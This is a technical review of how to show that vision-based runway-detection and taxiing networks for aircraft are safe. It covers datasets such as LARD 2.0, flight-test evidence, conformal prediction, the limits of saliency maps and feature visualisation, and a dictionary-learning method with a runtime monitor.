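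*Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a project in which a consortium that included Airbus Protect spent two years looking for better methods. The report does not necessarily reflect EASA's own position. The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tried existing tools on images and tables of numbers. None of the tools measured completeness or representativeness directly, or could isolate even a few of the factors. The consortium still considered the tools useful for organising an assessment, as long as experts analysed the results carefully. The project's aviation examples were air traffic control speech, damage inspection and collision avoidance, so it did not try the tools on images from a landing camera. For now, a claim that runway images are representative depends partly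 on expert judgement.

### LARD and LARD 2.0

Much of the public research on runway detection uses a dataset called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), first released in 2023. It contains synthetic images from Google Earth and a smaller number of real images from landing videos. It includes only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial traffic.

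*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the LARD dataset to about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 major airports. The images come from Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS satellite imagery and from two flight simulators, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. The ODD covers distances from 6 km to 280 m before the runway, positions up to 3 degrees to either side, and descent angles between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll in the farthest segment but only 10 in the nearest.

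The team divided the approach into three segments and drew ten random positions in each, giving 30 images per runway from each source. It drew them uniformly across the permitted ranges, so approaches near the edge of the ODD are much more common than in real flying. This makes the dataset more complete but less representative. Rendering the same positions with five sources varies their appearance but adds no runways. About half of the airports are in the test set. If each of those airports counts as one trial, a perfect score would only bound the failure rate at about 2.3 percent.

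The benchmark scores detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the runways with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap enough, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A standard detector scored 0.967 when the required overlap was one half, but 0.697 when the researchers averaged over stricter thresholds as well. These scores are useful for comparing detectors, but nobody can convert them directly into a failure rate per approach.

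Bougacha and colleagues also labelled runways just outside the ODD. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of these 8,178, or about 57 percent. Adding the outside runways to the training targets raised this to 95 percent. A network can therefore have some ability outside its ODD, and engineers can extend that ability by training on examples from just beyond the boundary.

More worrying, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources, even though all five sources show the same airports from the same positions. The change in appearance alone caused failures. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, but a real camera is in effect a sixth source, so that score does not show how the detector would perform on one.

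Little public evidence is available on that question. In the conference presentation *LARD 2.0*, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025) tried a detector on a cockpit video of a landing in Lanzarote, an airport missing from the LARD 2.0 dataset, but gave no scores. Neither the video nor the dataset includes bad conditions. Lanzarote was sunny, and the synthetic images assume ideal weather because some of their sources cannot show night or storms. The two flight simulators among those sources can, and the team plans to use them for this. Until then, a score on LARD 2.0 is not evidence of how a detector performs in fog, rain, snow or darkness.

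### A flight-tested system from 2021

Daedalean carried out the study by Balduzzi and colleagues with the FAA between September 2020 and September 2021. The technology is now several years old, but the study is still unusually informative because it reports both the statistical argument and the flight results.

To train the network that estimates the runway's geometry, the team used more than 200,000 hand-labelled real images from 14 airports and about 30,000 synthetic ones. The team did not assemble a proper test set, citing the cost and the early stage of the design, and used validation images instead. The network had to estimate, among other things, the vanishing point, where the two edges of the runway would meet if extended. The table shows its errors in the height of that point partway through training. If the network's predicted uncertainty is accurate, about 68 percent of errors should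 be within one predicted standard deviation.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within one predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 4.8 | 88% |
| Real, chosen at random | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| New approaches at Buochs | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches at Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The random real images make the network look more accurate than it is, because some were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On runways it had not trained on, the median error was about ten times larger, and the network was badly overconfident. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that it had memorised some aspects of its training runways. The 95th-percentile error was smallest on synthetic images, so good results on them would have been a poor guide to performance on real flights.

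Durand and colleagues suggest "healthy" overfitting, which means training on every runway where the aircraft will operate. For a cargo airline with 65 airports, this is a sensible way to avoid unfamiliar runways. It does not protect against unfamiliar weather or new construction at a familiar airport.

The Daedalean team also calculated how far the network's average error in service could differ from its average in testing. It divided each error by the network's predicted deviation and assumed that the results follow a normal distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two averages then differ by no more than

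$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scaled errors, $n$ is the number of independent test images and $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is a standard function related to the normal distribution. Assuming a million images and $\sigma$ below 5, and allowing one chance in 10 million that any of the guarantees fails, the margin is about 0.03 predicted deviations.

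That bound is tight, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. The team did not have a million images and treated its validation results as if they had come from a set that large. If 18 consecutive images provide only as much information as one independent image, the margin would be about four times wider. The team also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased. Most importantly, the bound concerns the average error, while safety depends on the largest errors. In the team's plots, the normal distribution fitted worst at the extremes.

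On 31 March 2021, the team flew the system on a Cessna 182 in Florida with FAA staff on board, making 18 approaches over two flights. It worked well on most of them, including three in strong sun glare at a runway absent from its training data. At another unfamiliar runway, it gave guidance on only two of four approaches. A parallel runway had come into view first, and the system could not identify the correct one. It detected that its uncertainty was too high and gave no guidance, which is safer than giving wrong guidance.

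Other problems were harder to foresee. While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river and two bridges that together looked like a runway. A slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance from a runway, even though the network made no error. As the light faded, the system detected the runway later and later, and the FAA pilots reported that it missed a runway they could still see. The camera's short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view.

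The detector for out-of-distribution inputs was switched off because it was unfinished, so a complete system might have caught some of these mistakes. Even 18 perfect approaches would have left an upper bound of about 15 percent on the failure rate. The flights were more useful for revealing problems, such as the river, that the team might never have thought to include in a dataset.

### Conformal prediction

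A different approach is to add a safety margin large enough to cover most of the network's errors. Conformal prediction sets this margin using examples with known answers, and it works with any trained network. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to the box that a detector draws around the runway, widening the box so that it is less likely to cut off a corner.

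1. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training, and chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$.
2. The detector draws a box on each image. For each of the four sides, the developer records how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one, in pixels. The number is negative if the predicted box has room to spare.
3. The developer sorts the $n$ numbers for each side and takes the one at position $(1-\alpha/4)(n+1)$, rounded up. Dividing $\alpha$ by four shares the permitted misses among the sides.
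4. In flight, the software moves each side of the predicted box outward by the corresponding number.

The enlarged box then contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Consider one side of the box and 99 calibration images. If a new image is of the same kind as these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking from smallest to largest, so the 90th smallest calibration error covers the new error at least 90 percent of the time. The errors need not follow a normal distribution and the network need not be accurate, although an inaccurate network needs larger margins.

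The researchers tested two detectors on the original LARD dataset with $\alpha = 0.3$, so at least 70 percent of the enlarged boxes should have contained the whole runway. The measured rates were 73.9 to 77.1 percent, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Under a strict score that counts a detection only if the box contains the entire runway, the original detectors scored about 1 out of 100, though their ordinary scores were above 96. With the margins, they scored 53 to 57.

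The guarantee therefore held, but missing part of the runway in up to 30 percent of images is far too often for a landing system. A developer can choose a smaller $\alpha$, but step 3 then requires at least $4/\alpha - 1$ calibration images, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list. A miss rate of at most one in 10,000 requires about 40,000 images. As with the bound from a perfect score, rarer failures require proportionally more independent data.

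The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. If thick haze affects one image in 1,000, the enlarged box could miss part of the runway in every hazy image without noticeably changing the overall percentage. A developer could calibrate separately for haze, but would need enough hazy images and a reliable way to recognise haze in flight.

Conditions that are missing from the calibration data cause a more basic problem. The ranking argument requires the calibration and flight images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any result. Suppose the developer calibrates in clear weather and finds that a margin of 10 pixels is enough. The aircraft then flies into wildfire smoke, and the detector places one side of the box 25 pixels too far inward in every image. The new errors would always rank at the top instead of being equally likely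 to take each place. Even the enlarged box would miss part of the runway every time, although the developer's documents would still list 90 percent coverage.

Some versions of conformal prediction widen their margins to allow for a change in the images, but the developer must first set a limit on the size of that change. The developer may have no good basis for choosing that limit for a condition that nobody foresaw.

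## Do explanations of single outputs reveal how a network will fail?

The best-known interpretability tools explain one output, or one small part of the network, at a time. Some mark the pixels that affected a prediction, and others generate an image that strongly activates a chosen unit.

### How to make a saliency map

A saliency map colours each pixel according to how much it affected the network's output. The simplest version is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is one output of the network for the image $x$, the map is

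$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a landing network, $S$ could be the predicted horizontal position of the runway's near left corner. Each value in the map is then the rate at which that prediction changes as the pixel gets brighter. A toy network with two pixels and the output $3x_1 + 0x_2$ has the gradient (3, 0), so its map marks the first pixel and leaves the second blank. In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image, and each gradient describes only the effect of small changes to its image.

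Gradient maps can look speckled, and many engineers prefer class activation mapping, which highlights whole regions. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, a 2026 paper on industrial inspection, lists class activation mapping among the most common explanation methods in that field. Grad-CAM is one version of the method.

1. The software runs the image through the network and stores the output of a late layer. This output consists of many coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some pattern appears.
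2. It computes the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to each cell, and averages over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. It adds the grids together using these weights and sets any negative totals to zero, which gives $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the image and overlays it as a heatmap.

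On a runway image, the engineer hopes the heat map will highlight the runway's edges and threshold markings, close to the corners that the network is locating. Highlights on the mown grass would suggest that the network is using the surroundings as a shortcut.

This method can be too coarse for landing images. If the image is 512 pixels wide and the grid has 16 columns, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a distant runway ten pixels wide could fit inside one cell. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on finding animals in aerial photographs, uses variants that keep more detail by multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead of an average. Setting negative totals to zero in step 3 is also a problem. In classification, a negative total is evidence against the class, but for a corner's horizontal position it may just mean that a pattern moves the corner left, which matters as much as moving it right.

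### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation generates a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network, such as a single neuron. The software starts with random noise and computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps many times. If the resulting image were full of white stripes, an engineer might conclude that the unit detects runway threshold markings. The method needs no test images, so in principle it could reveal a sensitivity to something that no dataset contains.

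### The case for explanations

These tools have exposed real shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case in which an explanation method called LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Reviewers can also inspect a heatmap and object to what they see, which they can't do with a table of weights. ZAL, an aviation research centre in Hamburg, began a project in 2021 to develop explanation methods that would enable certification. One test case is a network that picks landing sites for drones.

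Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue more broadly in *Explainable AI* that explanations can help distinguish real mechanisms from spurious correlations, and can reveal subtle precursors of rare events that are scarce in training data. They also warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding and needs its own validation.

Validating an explanation requires distinguishing three claims: that it is faithful to the network's computation, that a person can use it to detect a fault, and that it predicts what the network will do with an image it has not been tested on. Assurance in rare conditions depends on prediction, but most of the experiments concern faithfulness or fault detection.

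### Is the explanation faithful to the network?

A faithful saliency map should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

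Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Two other methods gave mixed results. The signs of the values in their maps lost any relation to the original almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network.

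Runways have long, high-contrast edges, which an edge detector would highlight without any access to the network. A saliency map that highlights the same edges is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them.

Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object and passed. A landing version of the test might use images with a runway and a parallel taxiway, and compare networks trained to find one or the other. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both original tests to object detectors, the kind of network that finds runways and traffic. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025)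 reported that randomising the weights greatly changed the maps from its newer type of image classifier, as it should. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but the map may still misrepresent it.

Feature visualisations can misrepresent what a network does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network whose visualisations were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. One altered unit passes on the signal of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut detector when the input is synthetic. Its visualisation therefore shows a donut, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. When the team altered every unit in the last layer this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method made all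 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

Aircraft developers are unlikely to build such a network, but the result shows that an auditor could not rely on visualisations to catch one who did. The team also checked an ordinary network, which is more relevant here. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those from cat photographs than activations from unrelated photographs were. The similarity increased only in the last third. The check covered one visualisation method on the last layer of one network, so better methods might pass it.

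### Can a person find the fault?

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag added to the hand X-rays of all children in one age group. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

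They then compared maps using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the scores for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
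|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present, faulty network: map against the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present, sound network: map against the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: faulty network's map against sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't use it. An engineer who relied on the maps could easily reject a sound network.

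The last row represents the case where an engineer has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods gave no sign of the fault in this case. Their scores support this most clearly for Guided Backprop, whose maps were nearly the same for both networks. The other methods' maps differed between the networks, but an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare them with, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposed another way to score explanations and argued that some may detect unknown cues.

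The team also planted a blurred background as a cue, and every saliency method revealed it poorly, even when the blur was present. Like the blur, haze and a dirty lens affect large areas of an image, so this may be the most relevant result for landing.

Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model. Among people who weren't warned about cues the classifier might use, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds the team tried. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 only for users of a method that measures how much the classifier depends on a concept the user names in advance.

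Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a classifier of everyday photographs. Four were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label images "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time. Another four were triggered by visual styles applied to the whole image, and the last four by ordinary objects, such as a fork, which often produced the label "cicada". Planting all 12 reduced accuracy on normal images by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning.

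The team first gave 16 saliency tools images that contained the patches, and measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's location. Most of the tools did little or no better than an edge detector, even though the test supplied images that an engineer would seldom have in practice.

They then tried nine tools that generate images from the network alone, including several kinds of feature visualisation. A thousand people, in ten groups of 100, looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, and no single tool raised the average success rate above 50 percent. Showing the output of all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for the visual styles.

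A developer looking for an unknown weakness has no list of eight options to choose from. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find. But 12 faults are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues do not regard failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

### Explanations of taxiing networks

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied a refinement of Grad-CAM to a taxiing network from an industrial partner. When they used it to find which pixels affected the estimated distance from the centreline, the map highlighted most of the image, which is of little help in identifying a shortcut the network may have learned.

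Explaining groups of neurons was more successful. Software extracted rules from 13,885 images about which neurons are on or off when the estimate is accurate to within a metre. One rule required five particular neurons to be off, and 1,792 images with accurate estimates satisfied it. A map of the pixels that affected those five neurons highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, which experts considered the right place to look.

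Another rule described larger errors. In one image sequence that satisfied it, the map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which the team thought was probably interfering with the estimate. In another, the map was blank, perhaps because there was no clear feature to use. Both diagnoses are plausible, but the team did not report removing the blue line to see whether the error disappeared.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) takes a different approach by proving that an explanation is faithful. It defines an explanation as a set of pixels such that, if they stay fixed and every other pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\delta$. The software takes one pixel at a time and uses a solver to check whether changing it, along with the pixels already excluded, could move the output by more than $\delta$. If so, it adds the pixel to the explanation; otherwise it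 excludes the pixel.

On taxiway images of 27 × 54 pixels, with $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, the explanations included the centreline, a more distant line and some bare tarmac at the bottom of the image. The tarmac apparently matters because the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. An engineer who expected only painted lines might have mistaken the inclusion of tarmac for a fault.

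The proof holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, but weather would change those too, so it does not establish Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the estimate would stay acceptable under modest changes, such as a difference in brightness due to weather. A pixel is included in the explanation only if the solver finds a change of up to 5 percent that moves the estimate too far, or runs out of time. Unless the solver ran out of time on every pixel in the explanation, the explanation is evidence that some small change to the whole image would cause an unacceptable error.

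### Does the explanation predict behaviour on a new image?

Even a perfectly faithful map and a perfectly competent reader would not be enough. Suppose a landing network places a corner at

$$y(x) = g(x) + 30\,\max(0,\; s(x) - 1)$$

where $g(x)$ is accurate in clear air and $s(x)$ is a measure of smoke that stays below 1 in every clear image. In clear images the second term is zero, and so is its gradient. The saliency map of $y$ is therefore identical to that of $g$. It correctly shows what the output depends on, and an expert would be right to find no fault in it. In smoke with $s(x) = 2$, the network misplaces the corner by 30 pixels.

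An expert could never distinguish this network from a sound one using gradient maps of clear images, no matter how many they studied. Training on clear images would not correct the fault either, because the extra term causes no error on them. An engineer might find the fault by testing the network in smoke or by examining its internal features directly, which is closer to the approach of Valentin and colleagues.

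Geirhos and colleagues proved a related limit for feature visualisation. Suppose a user knows which images activate a unit most and least, and that its activations on them are 10 and 0. A guess of 5 for any other image can be wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave quite differently on other images. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be more predictable. Knowing enough about its structure, such as a tight limit on how quickly its activations can change, can make some predictions possible.

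Rules that link a network's neuron activations to features of an image can hold perfectly on training images and fail on new ones. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints an earlier team's results for TaxiNet. That team labelled 450 images with features such as shadows and skid marks, and extracted rules for each feature. Every rule was right on all the training images that satisfied it. On the test images, the rule for shadows was still always right, but the rule for an aircraft on the centreline was right only 13.5 percent of the time, and the rule for an absence of skid marks was never right. The average over 12 rules was about 77 percent.

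Formica and colleagues could not repeat the test because Boeing's data are proprietary. Instead, they tried the method on images of handwritten digits and lymphoma, with far more training examples. The rules were right more than 99 percent of the time on test images, so more data seems to help a lot. However, the rules covered only about 60 percent of the digit images that had the relevant feature, and 46 percent of the lymphoma images. The test images also came from the same datasets as the training images, so these results do not show that the rules would hold in unfamiliar conditions.

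### Choosing what to test next

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations are a source of ideas about what to test and shouldn't be judged on prediction. Geirhos and colleagues recommend something similar for feature visualisation, which they would use to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

This is a good reply, because the follow-up test is valid even if the explanation is unfaithful. If a map suggests that a landing network uses the edge of the grass, engineers can render the same approaches with sand beside the runway and measure the errors. A misleading map would waste some of their time, but it would not make the network look safer than it is. The danger is that engineers will skip the test because a map looks reassuring.

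*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) tested a suspected cause of failure by altering a runway marking, which gave much stronger evidence of the cause than a highlighted region would have. A taxiing network appeared to confuse the marking, at the side of the runway, with the centreline. When the researchers covered it with a patch the colour of the runway, the simulated aircraft taxied successfully. When they made the marking fainter, the error in the network's position estimate decreased. At night the marking was too dark to cause confusion.

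But the team found that failure without a saliency map, by calculating the starting positions from which the aircraft would end up somewhere unsafe and examining what the camera recorded there. Other aids may also work as well as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which saliency maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images. To find out which approach works best for a landing network, a developer could plant faults in a copy of it and compare how many of them engineers find with each approach in the same amount of time.

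## Can the internal features of a landing network serve as safety evidence?

Saliency maps mark pixels but do not describe what a network computed from them. Other interpretability tools look for patterns that people can name in the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In 2026, Valentin and colleagues applied such tools to a landing network and proposed using the results as evidence for certification.

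Because nobody can yet explain every decision of a large network, one proposal is to require a minimum condition instead. The network should represent the geometry of the runway ("content") separately from incidental features such as colour grading, haze and lighting ("style"), and its predictions should depend mostly on content.

### A network that is easy to inspect

The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and passes information between them through many layers. It starts from DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image model trained on unlabelled pictures. The input is a 224 × 224 pixel crop, divided into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. For each patch $p$, the last layer outputs an embedding $z_p$, a list of 384 numbers that represents what the network has computed about that part of the image.

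A simple readout turns the embeddings into corner positions. For each runway corner $k$, it has a list of 384 weights, $w_k$, which it uses to calculate a score for every patch. A softmax function converts the 256 scores into positive shares $\alpha_{pk}$ that add up to 1. The predicted corner is the average of the patch centres $c_p$, weighted by these shares:

$$(\hat{u}_k, \hat{v}_k) = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{w_k^\top z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k^\top z_q}}$$

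If two neighbouring patches each have a share of one half, the predicted corner is midway between their centres. The network can therefore place a corner more precisely than the 14-pixel width of a patch.

The readout has only about 1,500 adjustable parameters, too few to do much of the processing needed to find a runway. Almost everything the prediction depends on must already be in the embeddings, so they are a sensible place to look for safety evidence.

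The task is easier than a real approach because the researchers assume an earlier stage has found the runway and cropped the image around it. About 64 percent of the images come from airports with parallel runways. In those, the researchers paint a small coloured block in the top left corner to show which runway the network should locate: red for left, blue for right and green for centre.

### Splitting embeddings into atoms

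A single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning. According to a widely used hypothesis, transformers represent a concept as a direction, a particular pattern across all 384 numbers. The embedding of a patch at the side of a runway might then be three times the "tarmac edge" direction plus the "dry grass" direction. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions from a large collection of unlabelled embeddings.

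Valentin and colleagues call the ingredients atoms. Let the columns of $Z$ be the embeddings, the columns of $D$ the atoms, and the columns $x_i$ of $X$ the amount of each atom in each embedding. The method looks for

$$\min_{D,\,X} \lVert Z - DX \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_i \rVert_0 \le 8$$

The first expression is the total squared error when atoms are used to rebuild the embeddings. The condition allows each embedding at most eight of the 512 available atoms. An algorithm called K-SVD alternates between two steps:

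1. It keeps the atoms fixed and describes each embedding. It picks the atom that matches best, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder until it has used eight atoms.
2. It then adjusts the atoms themselves to reduce the remaining error.

The researchers fitted the atoms to about 237,000 embeddings from 47,472 test images, mostly from the patches with the largest shares in the readout. Eight atoms per embedding accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in a held-out batch.

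This is a good fit on average, but rare conditions barely affect the average. A condition that appears in one image out of 10,000 would supply about 24 of the 237,000 embeddings. Devoting an atom to that condition would reduce K-SVD's total error very little, so the condition's effect on the embeddings might be spread over unrelated atoms or left unexplained. Valentin and colleagues list an analysis of the dictionary's coverage among the steps still needed for certification.

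### Sorting the atoms into content and style

Valentin and colleagues used four of the LARD 2.0 image sources, which all show the same runways: the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. An atom should be active about equally often in all four if it responds to the shape of a runway, but not if it responds to the colours of one satellite service.

For atom $j$ and source $s$, let $p_j^s$ be the fraction of patches in which the atom is active. The coefficient of variation measures how much this fraction differs between sources:

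$$\mathrm{CV}_j = \frac{\mathrm{std}_s(p_j^s)}{\mathrm{mean}_s(p_j^s)}$$

An atom that is active in 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 percent of patches has a coefficient of variation of 0.07. One that is active in 4.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 percent has a coefficient of about 1.5. The researchers labelled atoms with coefficients below the median as content and those with coefficients above it as style.

To check the labels, they displayed the patches that activated a few atoms most strongly. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms responded to rendering artefacts and background textures. A certification reviewer could examine these pictures. But the researchers describe the selection as slightly curated, and it covered only eight of the 512 atoms. A transformer also mixes information between patches, so a picture shows where an atom is active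 but not necessarily what activated it.

### How much of the prediction depends on content?

The researchers then estimated how much the readout uses each atom. Their reliance score is

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|$$

where $d_j$ is the atom and $W$ contains the readout weights for all four corners. The first factor measures how strongly the readout responds to the atom, and the second is the atom's average amount over all patches. Adding up the scores of the content atoms and dividing by the total gives the share of reliance on content.

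The team calculated this share for the pretrained network and for a network of the same design that they trained from scratch. The table gives averages over five training runs, with errors in pixels.

| Network | Mean error, training images | Mean error, test images | Median error, test images | Reliance on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 82% (± 5) |
| Trained from scratch | 1.7 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 80% (± 4) |

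The two networks did about equally well on the training images, but the one trained from scratch had much larger errors on new ones. If reliance on content predicted performance on new images, that network should have had a clearly lower content share. The shares differed by two percentage points, which is well within the variation between runs, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot explain the gap in performance.

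The researchers could fairly reply that reliance on content is only a minimum condition, which both networks meet, but such a condition is useful only if bad networks fail it. The study includes no network with a known shortcut, so it is unclear whether such a network would have a low score. The coloured block could be used to test this. When parallel runways are in view, changing the block's colour should move all four predicted corners to another runway, so the output ought to depend heavily on something unrelated to the runway's shape. The analysis leaves out the patch containing the block, but the block's effect must reach the other embeddings, and the researchers could check whether the score reflects it.

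### What the content label leaves out

The median split always labels half of the atoms as content. If a network had learned almost nothing except style, the less variable half of its atoms would still get that label. The 82 percent figure therefore means that the readout relies mainly on atoms that vary less than the rest, but these may still vary too much.

Even 50 percent may be the wrong baseline for comparison. Atoms that are active often score higher, and they may also tend to be active evenly across sources. If so, content atoms would receive more than half of the total score even with random readout weights. Repeating the calculation with random weights would show how much of the 82 percent is due to what the readout learned, but Valentin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

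A more basic problem is that the label measures whether an atom is stable across image sources, not whether it is relevant to the task. Suppose the network finds runways by looking for the edge of the mown grass. All four sources show the same airports, so grass beside a runway in one will usually appear in the others. An atom for the grass edge could easily be active at a similar rate in all four and count as content. The method would then classify this shortcut as evidence of sound reasoning, although the network would fail at a desert airfield.

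In a related example from Valentin and colleagues, an atom that responds to clear sky would be labelled content if all four sources, which are simulators and satellite images, showed clear skies. This is a realistic concern because LARD 2.0 assumes ideal weather. Real camera images may also contain lens flare, motion blur or sensor noise that none of the four sources reproduces, and atoms cannot be sorted by how they respond to conditions absent from the sources' images.

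The reliance score is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to rare failures. For example, if wildfire smoke affects one image in 1,000, an atom that is active only in those images, and counts for as much there as all other atoms combined, would make up only about 0.1 percent of the total score. The atom would look negligible to a reviewer, yet it could ruin every prediction on a smoky approach.

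Small influences can matter on ordinary images too. If an irrelevant feature shifts 2 percent of the readout's weight to a patch 100 pixels away, the predicted corner moves two pixels, which is enough to matter when the runway is distant. However, the reliance score can exaggerate the effect of style. An atom that is equally strong in every patch, as one representing an overall colour cast might be, raises all 256 patch scores by the same amount. The softmax cancels this, so the atom has no direct effect on the corners, but it still adds to the reliance score.

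The direct way to settle these doubts is to remove atoms one at a time and measure how far the predicted corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this to future work, and also want a formal specification of which atoms should count as content for a given task. That would help with the grass problem, because engineers could decide in advance that the network may use threshold markings but not vegetation.

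### A check for missing runway features

The second part of the proposal is a runtime monitor that rejects a prediction when the image's embeddings lack the features the prediction normally depends on. An image rejected this way is "out-of-model-scope" in Valentin and colleagues' sense. The monitor is meant to catch images that look normal and produce confident predictions even though the network has found little of the runway's structure in them.

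It works in three steps:

1. It averages the patch embeddings, using the shares from the readout, to get one summary embedding for the image.
2. It describes the summary with up to eight atoms, and records only whether each atom is present ($a_j = 1$) or absent ($a_j = 0$).
3. It calculates the probability that the image is in scope, $\hat{p} = \sigma\left(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\right)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

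The constant $b$ cannot be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ cannot be negative. An image with none of the relevant atoms is therefore rejected, and each relevant atom can only make acceptance more likely. Training also penalises large weights, which reduces most of them to zero. At one setting of the penalty, the classifier used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78 percent of these were content atoms.

The in-scope images for training and testing were ordinary crops that contained the runway. The out-of-scope images were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. On held-out images, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, which means it scores a randomly chosen in-scope crop higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope crop about 96 percent of the time.

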